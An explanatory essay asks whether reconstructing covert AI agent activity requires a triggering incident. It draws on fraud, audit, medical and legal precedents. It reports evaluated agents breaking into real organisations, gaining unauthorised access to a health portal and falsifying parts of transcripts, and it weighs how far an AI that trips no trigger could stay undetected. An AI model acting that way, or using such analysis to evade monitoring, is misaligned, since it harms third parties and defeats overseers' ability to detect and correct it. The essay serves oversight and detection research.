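# Why forensic reconstruction of covert AI activity usually needs a triggering incident

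## What a triggering incident is and what the claim says

Forensic reconstruction means using surviving records to establish who did what, when and how. Investigators developed it for crimes, frauds and computer break-ins, and they now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Computers record much of what an agent does, but those records have no effect until someone reads them.

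On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, flagged unusual data transfers leaving one of its test systems. Within minutes, staff began reviewing what the agents under test had been doing. They found that some agents had been acting without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this had gone on since 25 July, so evidence had been accumulating for three days before the alert prompted anyone to read it.

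This is an example of covert AI activity, meaning actions by an AI that its operators did not authorise and do not know about, whether or not the AI meant to hide them. Cases like it suggest that people reconstruct covert AI activity only after something prompts them to investigate. If this claim holds without exception, an AI whose activity never prompted an investigation would never be found out. The claim depends heavily on what counts as prompting an investigation.

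### Records, checks and triggers

A log is a system's automatic record of events, such as commands run or connections opened. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset. Because this definition is so broad, most log entries concern nothing of interest.

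A transcript is the record of one agent run, with the agent's actions, their results and often its written reasoning. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) had the open-source assistant OpenClaw perform a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies. Transcripts were the richest traces they found, because they hold the conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls. An investigator can use a network log to establish that data left a machine at 9:14, but needs a transcript to establish what the agent was trying to do.

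The term "log" has no settled meaning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses it for an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark test, which is close to a transcript. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use "activity log" more broadly, to also cover the filters and other code around the model.

"Audit" is a looser word. Accountants use it for a planned examination of the books, while AI researchers often use it for scrutiny of a model before release. AISI said after its July discovery that it was auditing past evaluations, meaning it was searching old runs for behaviour that staff had missed. It is clearer to call this a retrospective review and to keep "audit" for a planned examination against some standard. An audit is then one form of routine check, which is an examination done on schedule, continuously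 or at random, without suspicion of the case examined.

A trigger is a specific event or piece of information that gives someone a reason to examine particular records. Ezell and colleagues define agent incidents by the harm they cause, directly or indirectly, but a trigger can be a harmless oddity. Someone does have to notice it, so unnoticed harm is not a trigger.

Fraud examiners have the longest experience of sorting triggers. The methods of first detection in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of frauds that people commit against their own employers, include several that carry over to AI. With a few additions, the main kinds are:

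- A tip, in which a person who knows or suspects something speaks up. Employees, customers and suppliers all do this.
- An alert, in which software flags a record because it matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern, as at AISI.
- Visible damage, such as missing money or a system that stops working.
- Outside notice, in which the police or another organisation passes on something it has already found.
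- An accident, in which someone looking for something else comes across the evidence.
- A confession. For an agent, this would be an unprompted account of what it had done.
- A trigger elsewhere, in which an incident at one organisation leads another to examine its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is an account of such a search by an AI developer, after its rival OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

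The professional literature tends to define forensic work as a response to a trigger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define AI forensics as "post incident" to distinguish it from continuous monitoring and auditing. Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006), in the older *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, are less strict and allow forensic techniques for ordinary troubleshooting as well as for crimes and security incidents. But of their four stages (collection, examination, analysis and reporting), analysis is where investigators answer the questions that were "the impetus" for collecting the data, so somebody must have had a question beforehand.

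None of this is evidence for the claim. If forensics means work that follows an incident, then it needs an incident by definition. An analyst who reconstructed the same sequence of events from the same files, without an incident to prompt it, would have done the same work under another name.

### From event to reconstruction

Between an agent's act and an investigator's account of it lie five steps, and the process can fail at any of them.

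The system has to record the event, and some evidence barely lasts long enough to be recorded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of AI evidence by how fast they decay. The first is the working memory of the AI chips, which may be overwritten within a single request. The second is the full text in the model's context when it acted, which is usually lost when the request ends unless the operator's system saved it. They observe that the main difficulty with ordinary logs is often whether any exist.

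Someone then has to keep the record. Scarfone and Souppaya distinguish log retention, which is routine archiving, from log preservation, which is keeping logs that would normally be discarded because they show activity of particular interest. Preservation requires somebody to know already that the activity is interesting, so until a trigger arrives, a record lasts only as long as the routine schedule allows. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for agents, with complete activity logs kept for a default period and for longer if an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic's practice in 2025 of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a rule like that, a tip in the sixth week may arrive after the records have been deleted.

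Next, a person or program has to look at the record and recognise what it shows, which can be difficult. The agents in Anthropic's old test runs had instructions to break into fictional companies, and some broke into real ones. A reader who did not check whether the target was real could easily have mistaken the intrusion for part of the exercise.

Finally, the investigator has to connect the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match prompts, tool calls and policy checks, but only the company that supplied the model can connect the steering to corrupted training examples. An outside regulator starts with little more than the assistant's outputs. Investigators cannot always fill a gap by running the agent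 again because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, identical inputs may not leave identical traces.

A simple product captures most of this. Let *L* mean that someone looks at the relevant records, *I* that the records are intact (the system made them, someone kept them, and nothing has falsified them), and *R* that the reader recognises the event. Then:

P(reconstruction) = P(*L*) × P(*I* given *L*) × P(*R* given *L* and *I*)

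Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. Investigators would then reconstruct 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 28 of every 100 covert episodes. Of the other 72, they would miss 50 because nobody looks, 10 because the records are missing or false, and 12 because a reader has good records but fails to see what they show. The formula somewhat overestimates success, since it assumes that an investigator who recognises the event can always work out what happened.

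The middle factor matters in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts from the OpenAI break-in, though always on a small scale.

The chances are conditional because the reason for looking affects every later step. A tip that names an account and a date gives the reader something to search for, which raises the chance of recognition. A prompt alert lets staff stop the deletion of logs, but if the police notify them a year later, there may be nothing left to preserve. A routine check starts without a lead, so it is probably worth less than a single check by an investigator who has one. But the claim rests mainly on the case where nobody looks, because the product is then zero however good the logs are.

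### Three strengths of the claim

"Reconstruction needs a trigger" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets used in support of another.

The frequency claim is that most reconstructions begin with a trigger. The necessity claim is that no reconstruction happens without one. The evasion claim is that if an AI avoids every trigger, its activity is never reconstructed.

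The frequency claim can be true while the evasion claim is false. Suppose 60 of 100 covert episodes set off a trigger. Investigators reconstruct 30 of those 60, and routine checks lead them to reconstruct 2 of the other 40. Then 30 of the 32 reconstructions, or 94%, began with a trigger, so the frequency claim is true. But an episode that set off no trigger still had a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered. An AI that acted covertly many times would face that chance each time, so it could eventually be caught, contrary to the evasion claim.

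Even if every known reconstruction followed a triggering incident, reconstruction without one could still be possible. If each of the 40 quiet episodes has an independent 1 in 20 chance of discovery, all 40 will escape discovery about 13% of the time (0.95^40), and an observer will see only triggered reconstructions. The sample is also a problem, because statistics on how investigations begin come only from discovered cases and the evasion claim is about undiscovered ones.

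The necessity claim comes closer to implying the evasion claim, but whether it does depends on what "avoids every trigger" means. An AI could conceivably avoid every trigger that its own conduct could cause, by doing no visible damage, tripping no alert and giving nobody grounds for a tip. But it cannot control what happens at another company. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The intrusions had not led anyone to investigate, and investigators reconstructed them because of something that different models had done elsewhere.

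If "every trigger" covers only an AI's own conduct, the evasion claim is false as a universal statement, though the necessity claim can still be true. If it also includes accidents and other organisations' incidents, the evasion claim does follow from the necessity claim. But an AI would then need luck as well as care to avoid every trigger, so the evasion claim gives much less assurance to anyone hoping to stay hidden.

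### When a routine check turns something up

It is also unclear whether a reconstruction began with a trigger when a scheduled check, not prompted by suspicion, found an anomaly that led to a full investigation. This ambiguity probably causes more confusion than the others.

ACFE makes a related distinction between passive and active detection. Detection is passive when the organisation made no effort to find the fraud, as with a police notice, an accident or a confession. It is active when the organisation searched for fraud, as with management review, account reconciliation or monitoring. Tips can be either. The distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether an investigation usually needs a triggering incident, because an active method also has to produce something odd before anyone investigates further.

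On a broad reading, the anomaly also counts as a trigger. The necessity claim is then nearly true by definition, since nobody reconstructs an event without first noticing something. The evasion claim becomes hard to satisfy, because an AI would have to get past every scheduled, continuous and random check that anyone runs to avoid every trigger.

On a narrow reading, a trigger must exist before the check and independently of it. The necessity claim is then empirical, and a single reconstruction that began with a routine check would refute it. The evasion claim also becomes stronger, since it implies that an AI that disturbs nothing is safe even from an operator who reads a random sample of transcripts every day.

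An argument goes wrong when it switches between the broad and narrow readings. The broad reading, that every investigation starts with something noticed, is easy to show, but the conclusion that an AI will stay hidden if it causes no disturbance requires the narrow one.

AISI's discovery can be classed as either routine or triggered. The first look was routine, because AISI's security monitoring was general and not aimed at these agents, but that monitoring produced an alert, which prompted staff to read the transcripts. The case supports the necessity claim if one counts the alert, and is evidence against it if one counts the monitoring. This ambiguity can be resolved in any case by asking separately what prompted the first look at any record of the event and what prompted the full reconstruction. A trigger of some sort nearly always prompts the full reconstruction, so the disagreement is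 about the first look. That disagreement matters in practice because an organisation can choose to fund more routine checks, but has no such control over whether it receives a tip.

There are three competing views on how to resolve that disagreement. The first is that reconstruction needs a trigger, because there are too many records, and reading them takes too much work, for anyone to begin without a reason. The second is that routine and random checks can start a reconstruction without prior suspicion, so an AI that disturbed nothing could still be discovered. The third is that a trigger may be necessary, but no covert actor can avoid every trigger, because some depend on events and people outside its control.

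## The view that reconstruction waits for a trigger

ACFE's *CFE Code of Professional Standards Interpretation and Guidance* requires professional fraud examiners to have predication before they open an investigation. Predication means circumstances that would lead a reasonable, trained and careful person to believe that fraud has occurred, is occurring or will occur. Examiners must also set the examination's priorities at the outset and keep reassessing its grounds and scope. People who think reconstruction needs a trigger consider this sensible and expect investigators of AI agents to end up working the same way.

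### Why investigators want grounds first

ACFE does not give reasons for the rule, but one can infer three from the rules around it. The most obvious is cost, since the same standard requires examiners to strive for efficiency, and a client has to agree before new suspicions make the work much slower or more expensive. Another is fairness. An examiner who settles on a suspect at the start and gathers only evidence against that person breaches the duty of objectivity, and the temptation to do so is probably greater without real grounds for suspicion. The third is privacy, since an examiner who intentionally violates a suspect's privacy breaks the code even where the violation is not a crime.

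Of these reasons, only cost applies fully to AI agents. Privacy matters when transcripts contain customers' conversations, because reading them intrudes on the customer whatever the agent did, but test runs involving fictional companies rarely contain private information. Fairness matters less for an agent than for an employee, though a hasty verdict can still mislead the people who have to fix the problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by AI safety researchers, makes this point about models that seem to have acted against their developers. A bad action does not prove that the model meant harm, and researchers who have investigated such cases have mostly found benign explanations. The post proposes "model forensics" to find out why a model acted as it did, starting after someone has caught the action.

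Predication also limits how far an investigation reaches. Examiners have no duty to follow leads outside the scope they agreed with the client. They must report significant leads, and the client then decides whether to widen the work. A thorough investigation can therefore miss covert activity unrelated to the original suspicion, even when the evidence is in a neighbouring folder.

But the rule covers only investigations. Examiners don't need predication for a fraud risk assessment, consulting or an ordinary audit. If an audit turns up evidence of fraud, that evidence can be the predication for a full examination. So even the profession with the strictest rule about triggers accepts that routine work can produce one.

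### What a financial audit can promise

Auditors examine company accounts every year without suspecting anybody, but they seek only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error or falsehood large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A small theft can fall below that threshold. Auditors also test selected items, since reading every transaction would take too long.

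A properly conducted audit can still miss a large fraud, mainly because fraudsters hide what they do. Under auditing standards, this is an inherent limitation of an audit. The accounting firm Crowe, in *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026), lists collusion, falsified documents, complex transactions and managers who override controls as the features that separate fraud from honest error.

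The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is changing the international rules on this. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) takes effect for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may adopt it sooner. According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), the board moved the auditor's responsibilities to the front of the standard and separated them from the inherent limitations of an audit. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Pakistan explains in *ASEB Circular 01* that these limitations do not reduce the auditor's obligation to obtain adequate evidence. The revision also adds a "stand-back" step, in which auditors reassess the risk of fraud before they finish.

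Auditors must do some of this work whether or not anyone is suspicious. Ciferi's *ISA 240 fraud guide* lists what they must do in every audit: test journal entries (the individual bookkeeping records), look for bias in accounting estimates, and ask whether significant unusual transactions had a business purpose. Audits therefore fit poorly with the claim that nobody looks without a trigger. They fit better with the weaker claim that people look less deeply and promise less without one.

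### The arithmetic of false alarms

The strongest argument for waiting is that when covert activity is rare, even a very accurate check will flag far more harmless records than real cases.

Suppose a developer holds 10 million transcripts, of which 20 contain covert activity. An automated check catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Then:

False alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,980 ≈ 10,000

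Share of flags that are real = 20 ÷ (20 + 10,000) ≈ 0.2%, or about 1 in 500

The check clears 99.9% of harmless transcripts and catches every covert one, but nearly all the transcripts it flags are harmless. At half an hour each, reading the flagged transcripts would take about 5,000 hours, which is roughly three years of full-time work for one person, or 250 hours for each real case. Someone who has just read 400 harmless transcripts in a row may be skimming by the time a real one arrives.

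Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI systems, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI agents often act too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead.

A trigger helps because it leaves fewer records to search. Suppose the 10 million transcripts are spread evenly over 100 days and 20 computer systems, with 50 accounts on each system. An outside company then reports a break-in. Four of the 20 covert runs were responsible, all on the same day and from the same account. The table shows what the same check would produce as the investigator learns more.

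| What the investigator knows | Transcripts to search | Covert runs among them | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| The day | 100,000 | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| The day and the system | 5,000 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| The day, the system and the account | 100 | 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. What changes is how common covert runs are among the transcripts it reads. In general:

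Odds that a flag is real = odds before the check × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the catch rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.001, so a flag multiplies the odds by 1,000. Without a trigger, the odds that a given transcript is covert start at about 1 to 500,000, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 500. Once the investigator knows the day and the system, the odds start at about 1 to 1,250, and a flag raises them to about 4 to 5. If the investigator also knows the account, only 100 transcripts remain, and one person could read them in a little over a week without any automated check.

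With the narrower search, the investigator finds the 4 runs behind the break-in but learns nothing about the other 16 unless something in those 4 gives a new lead.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the false-alarm argument gets weaker as covert activity becomes more common. If 2,000 of the 10 million transcripts contained covert activity, one in six of the same check's flags would be correct, and an untriggered search would look much more worthwhile.

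### Legal duties that begin with knowledge

The law gives companies little reason to search before they know of a problem, because most duties to report or investigate an AI incident start when someone learns of it.

Under California's SB 53, for example, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control over a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens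 outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's server and injures nobody may well fall outside the definition. After the summer's break-ins, Whitford (2026) noted in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* that US lawmakers had yet to settle how to handle serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam went further in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, calling the reporting of such incidents "still voluntary".

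The European Union's AI Act has a similar sequence. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps to run critical infrastructure, must report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused it or probably did. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but deaths and some other cases have shorter deadlines. The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so covert activity that has harmed nobody usually creates no duty to report or investigate.

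These provisions take effect at different times. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it supports the wider rules on high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, in some cases until August 2028. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and the Commission's power to enforce this dates from August 2026.

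Rules of this kind work badly when no single event stands out. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system causes each incident on one occasion. The paper's example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Nobody could have named a moment when a reportable incident occurred.

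A case in Australia shows that a duty to report incidents once a company learns of them can begin well after the incident itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was looking up public health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. The Australian government heard only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and has since announced that it will make such reports compulsory. A 15-day deadline could have made OpenAI notify the government sooner, but not in June or July, when it did not yet know about the access.

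Legal duties that apply only to what a company knows may even discourage it from searching. Reading old transcripts might uncover something the company has to disclose, and it breaks no law by leaving them unread. This is probably the best legal argument for expecting most reconstructions to begin only after a trigger.

Some reformers would deliberately keep the trigger. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal investigator for AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new investigator could compel documents and testimony, but to protect developers' legitimate interests, its investigations would "open only upon clear triggers" and stay bound to the incident, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Predication protects fraud suspects in much the same way.

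Some oversight duties apply even without an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. However, a company could meet both duties without reading many transcripts.

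### METR's call for root-cause investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, on 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating such cases, listed on its *Updates* page as *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. As the title suggests, the proposed work begins after an incident.

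According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. The investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for instance by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

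Reconstruction requires a great deal of access. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. To go deeper, the developer could remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to last weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

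These investigations take too many resources to run on every transcript, so investigators need some event to direct them to particular cases. METR proposes then searching training data for similar behaviour. That search could uncover episodes that had never alarmed anyone, so one trigger could lead to many reconstructions.

What investigators can examine still depends on the company. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI let METR's researchers examine only the week of the Hugging Face attack, although the whole episode lasted about two months. In October 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, and that both companies had agreed to host outside "embedded evaluators" who could follow a model's development from the inside. These evaluators would not have to wait for an incident, but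 the companies grant their access voluntarily too.

### Cost and the second check

The rules, the arithmetic and the law give good reasons to expect that most reconstructions will begin with a trigger, but they do not show that a search without one must fail. In the false-alarm example, the check found all 20 covert runs without a trigger, and the only obstacle was the 5,000 hours of reading. At $100 an hour, that reading would cost about $500,000, or $25,000 for each covert run. A developer might readily pay that to catch agents breaking into hospitals but not to catch agents exaggerating their test scores.

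A second, more careful check can also reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it examines the 10,020 flagged transcripts, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. About 100 false alarms and 19 real cases remain, so roughly one flag in six is real, and a person can read them all in 60 hours. This saves the developer nearly three years of work, though it misses one covert run.

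The second check only works if it uses information the first did not, such as network logs or a list showing which targets were real companies. A model that rereads the same transcript for the same signs will tend to make the same mistakes. If it dismisses only 80% of the false alarms, 2,000 remain and about one flag in 106 is real. That is better than one in 500 but still leaves a lot to read.

The second check can also be too forgiving. METR analysed the Hugging Face transcripts with help from AI models similar to those under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that this analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". A credulous check is good at clearing false alarms because it accepts innocent explanations, but it also accepts the explanations of an agent that acted covertly. If it kept only half of the real cases,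 it would dismiss 10 of the 20 covert runs, and nobody would notice unless someone reviewed a random sample of the dismissed flags.

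## The view that routine and random checks can start a reconstruction

A developer can also draw a random sample from all its transcripts, including those no check has flagged. People who think a search can succeed without a trigger rely on samples like this and on statistics computed on a schedule. Much of their best evidence comes from medicine, where both methods have uncovered problems that reporting systems had missed.

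### What a random sample can find

Suppose that *k* of *N* records are covert, and that someone reads a randomly chosen fraction *f* of all the records. Each covert record has a chance of 1 − *f* of staying outside the sample, so all *k* stay outside it with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*. Then:

P(the sample contains at least one covert record) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

*N* does not appear on the right-hand side. It matters only because it determines how much work it takes to read a given fraction.

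In the earlier example, a developer held 10 million transcripts, of which 20 were covert. If it reads 0.1% of them at random, its chance of reading at least one covert run is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. That sample contains 10,000 transcripts and, at half an hour each, takes 5,000 hours to read. Reading the automated check's flags takes the same time, and those flags included all 20 covert runs. For a 95% chance of reading at least one covert run through random sampling, the developer would have to read about 14% of the transcripts, or 1.4 million, which would take 700,000 hours.

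Random reading works far better against frequent misconduct:

| Covert transcripts among 10 million | Chance that a 0.1% sample contains one | Share to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 2% | 14% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.15% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 0.015% |

The chance that random reading finds a single act equals the fraction of runs read. Random reading is therefore a poor defence against one theft of a model's weights, which may be the covert act a developer most wants to catch. But if agents misbehave in one of every 5,000 runs, a 0.1% sample will probably include a case.

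These figures assume that readers recognise every covert run they read. If they recognise only half, *f* is effectively halved, and the 86% in the table falls to 63%.

Without suspecting any particular run, a developer can improve the odds by reading more of the transcripts where covert activity could do the most damage. Suppose 15 of the 20 covert runs are among 100,000 transcripts from agents with access to the live internet. Reading a random 10% of those transcripts also takes 5,000 hours, but it gives a 79% chance of including at least one of the 15.

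A random sample is useful even when readers find nothing in it. If competent readers find no covert activity in 10,000 random transcripts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Up to about 3,000 of the 10 million runs could still be covert. But triggered investigations can't set even that upper limit, because they provide no information about the runs that nobody had a reason to examine.

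### Unreported harm in hospitals

US hospitals have mostly relied on staff to report harm to patients, much as companies rely on tips. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested how much harm these reports miss. They searched 795 randomly chosen records of adults admitted to three US hospitals in October 2004 for adverse events, meaning physical injuries that medical care caused or contributed to.

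The study compared three methods on the same patients: the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, software that searches discharge codes, and the Global Trigger Tool. In the last, trained staff read each chart for cues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. If they find one, they investigate whether the patient came to harm, and a physician reviews their conclusion. The study calls these cues "triggers", but staff find them only after opening a randomly chosen chart, so the cues do not prompt the initial review.

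The chart readers found 354 adverse events, the software 35 and the reporting systems 4. American Medical News (2011) published the breakdown by severity:

| Severity of harm | Chart reading | Software | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, needed a longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed a life-saving intervention | 14 | 0 | 0 |
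| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Most of the additional harm the chart readers found was temporary, and they found no more deaths than the software did. But they also found emergencies in 14 patients that both other methods missed.

At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team reviewed all the available information on the same patients to check the methods. Of the patients who had suffered an adverse event according to this review, chart reading identified 94.9%, the software 5.8% and the reporting system none.

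This is a good reason to be careful with the frequency claim. If a hospital had learned of harm only from staff reports, all its investigations would have begun with a report, and it would have missed about 99% of the events in the study.

However, the staff in these hospitals may not have been trying to hide anything. Chart readers can find only harm that someone wrote down, and a nurse who records giving an antidote usually has no reason to lie about it. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that misbehave openly in their transcripts than about those that falsify them.

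Hospitals also run such checks routinely. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed hospital where staff reviewed 20 random records every month from 2009 to 2012. Such a small sample works because harm is common. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in a third of admissions, and at that rate 20 records would almost certainly include one. If a developer read 20 of its 10 million transcripts each month, it would have a 0.004% chance each month of reading one of the 20 covert runs.

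False alarms are common in this work too. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports that 71 review teams in Sicily read 14,706 random records from 44 public hospitals. They found at least one cue in 37.9% of the records but a confirmed adverse event in only 6.6%, so more than four in five records with a cue contained no confirmed harm. The hospitals could tolerate this because the reviewers already had the chart and could follow up a cue by reading more of it.

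### False data in clinical trials

Researchers who invent data have something to hide, which makes them a closer comparison for covert AI activity. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 randomised trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. Randomised trials assign patients to treatments by chance. Carlisle, an editor at the journal, counted data as false if they included copied figures or rows, impossible values or incorrect calculations, a definition that covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

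Carlisle had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, for 153 of the trials, and found false data in 67 of those trials (44%). He had only the manuscript and supporting documents for the other 373, and found false data in 6 (2%).

The two groups are not directly comparable, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. Until early 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets only when something about a trial looked suspicious. It then made the check routine for the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, asking everyone there for spreadsheets, but this was still not a sample of all trials.

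The change of policy allows a comparison of checks made with and without suspicion. In the suspicion-led period, Carlisle found false data in 8 of the 16 spreadsheets he obtained (50%). After the change, he found false data in 48 of 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries (44%). These totals are the sum of the national counts in an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020). Sixteen spreadsheets are too few for a precise comparison, but suspicion seems to have added surprisingly little to the chance of finding false data in a spreadsheet. The share of all submissions in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after it.

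The early system performed badly because its main alert was weak. Most requests for spreadsheets followed a statistical test of whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the reported differences between groups of patients at the start of a trial. A lower probability made a trial more suspicious, but the probability was above 1 in 100 for 61 of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data. He concluded that a journal that asked for spreadsheets only when this probability was low would miss most such trials.

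Carlisle told Ioannidis that each spreadsheet took about three hours on average. At that rate, 153 spreadsheets took around 460 hours, or 7 hours for each trial with false data. The automated check in the earlier example needed 250 hours of reading for each covert run, mainly because covert runs were much rarer than trials with false data.

Even so, Carlisle sometimes missed false data at first and found it only on a second or third look. In one spreadsheet he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants whose age, height or weight had changed between trials, and he saw this only when he read the spreadsheets side by side. Ioannidis adds that Carlisle mostly caught crude fabrication, and that more skilful manipulators would have escaped detection. No second assessor checked Carlisle's judgements.

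The journal's editorial team later requested patient data for every randomised trial it sent to peer review from June 2023 to February 2024 (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). The team wanted to find out how often authors would share their data, but the same request would also support a check that did not depend on suspicion or country.

### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Greater Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients, according to the public inquiry findings Dyer reports in *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds*. The killings began in the 1970s and ended only with his arrest in 1998. Each death was recorded on a certificate, and Shipman signed many of these himself.

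The first police investigation began with a tip in March 1998, when Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, told the coroner that Shipman's patients were dying in unusual numbers. Her practice had lost 14 of its 9,500 patients in three months. Shipman had about a third as many patients, and Reynolds knew of 16 who had died and gone for cremation in the same period. Many were elderly women he had found dead at home, fully dressed.

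The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003) explains why this failed. The detective did not understand the importance of the death rates. He asked the local health authority for help, and its medical adviser read the records of 14 of the dead patients. Thirteen were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in 10 cases. But the adviser knew and respected Shipman, expected to find nothing wrong, and found innocent explanations for anything odd. Police closed the investigation on 17 April, and Shipman then killed three more people.

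The investigation that succeeded began in July, after the death of Kathleen Grundy, whose will Shipman had forged. The judge who led the inquiry called the will a "crude forgery" that made detection inevitable. The case fits the frequency claim well, but it also shows that a trigger guarantees very little, since the earlier investigation failed even though Reynolds's tip was accurate and investigators had relevant records within days.

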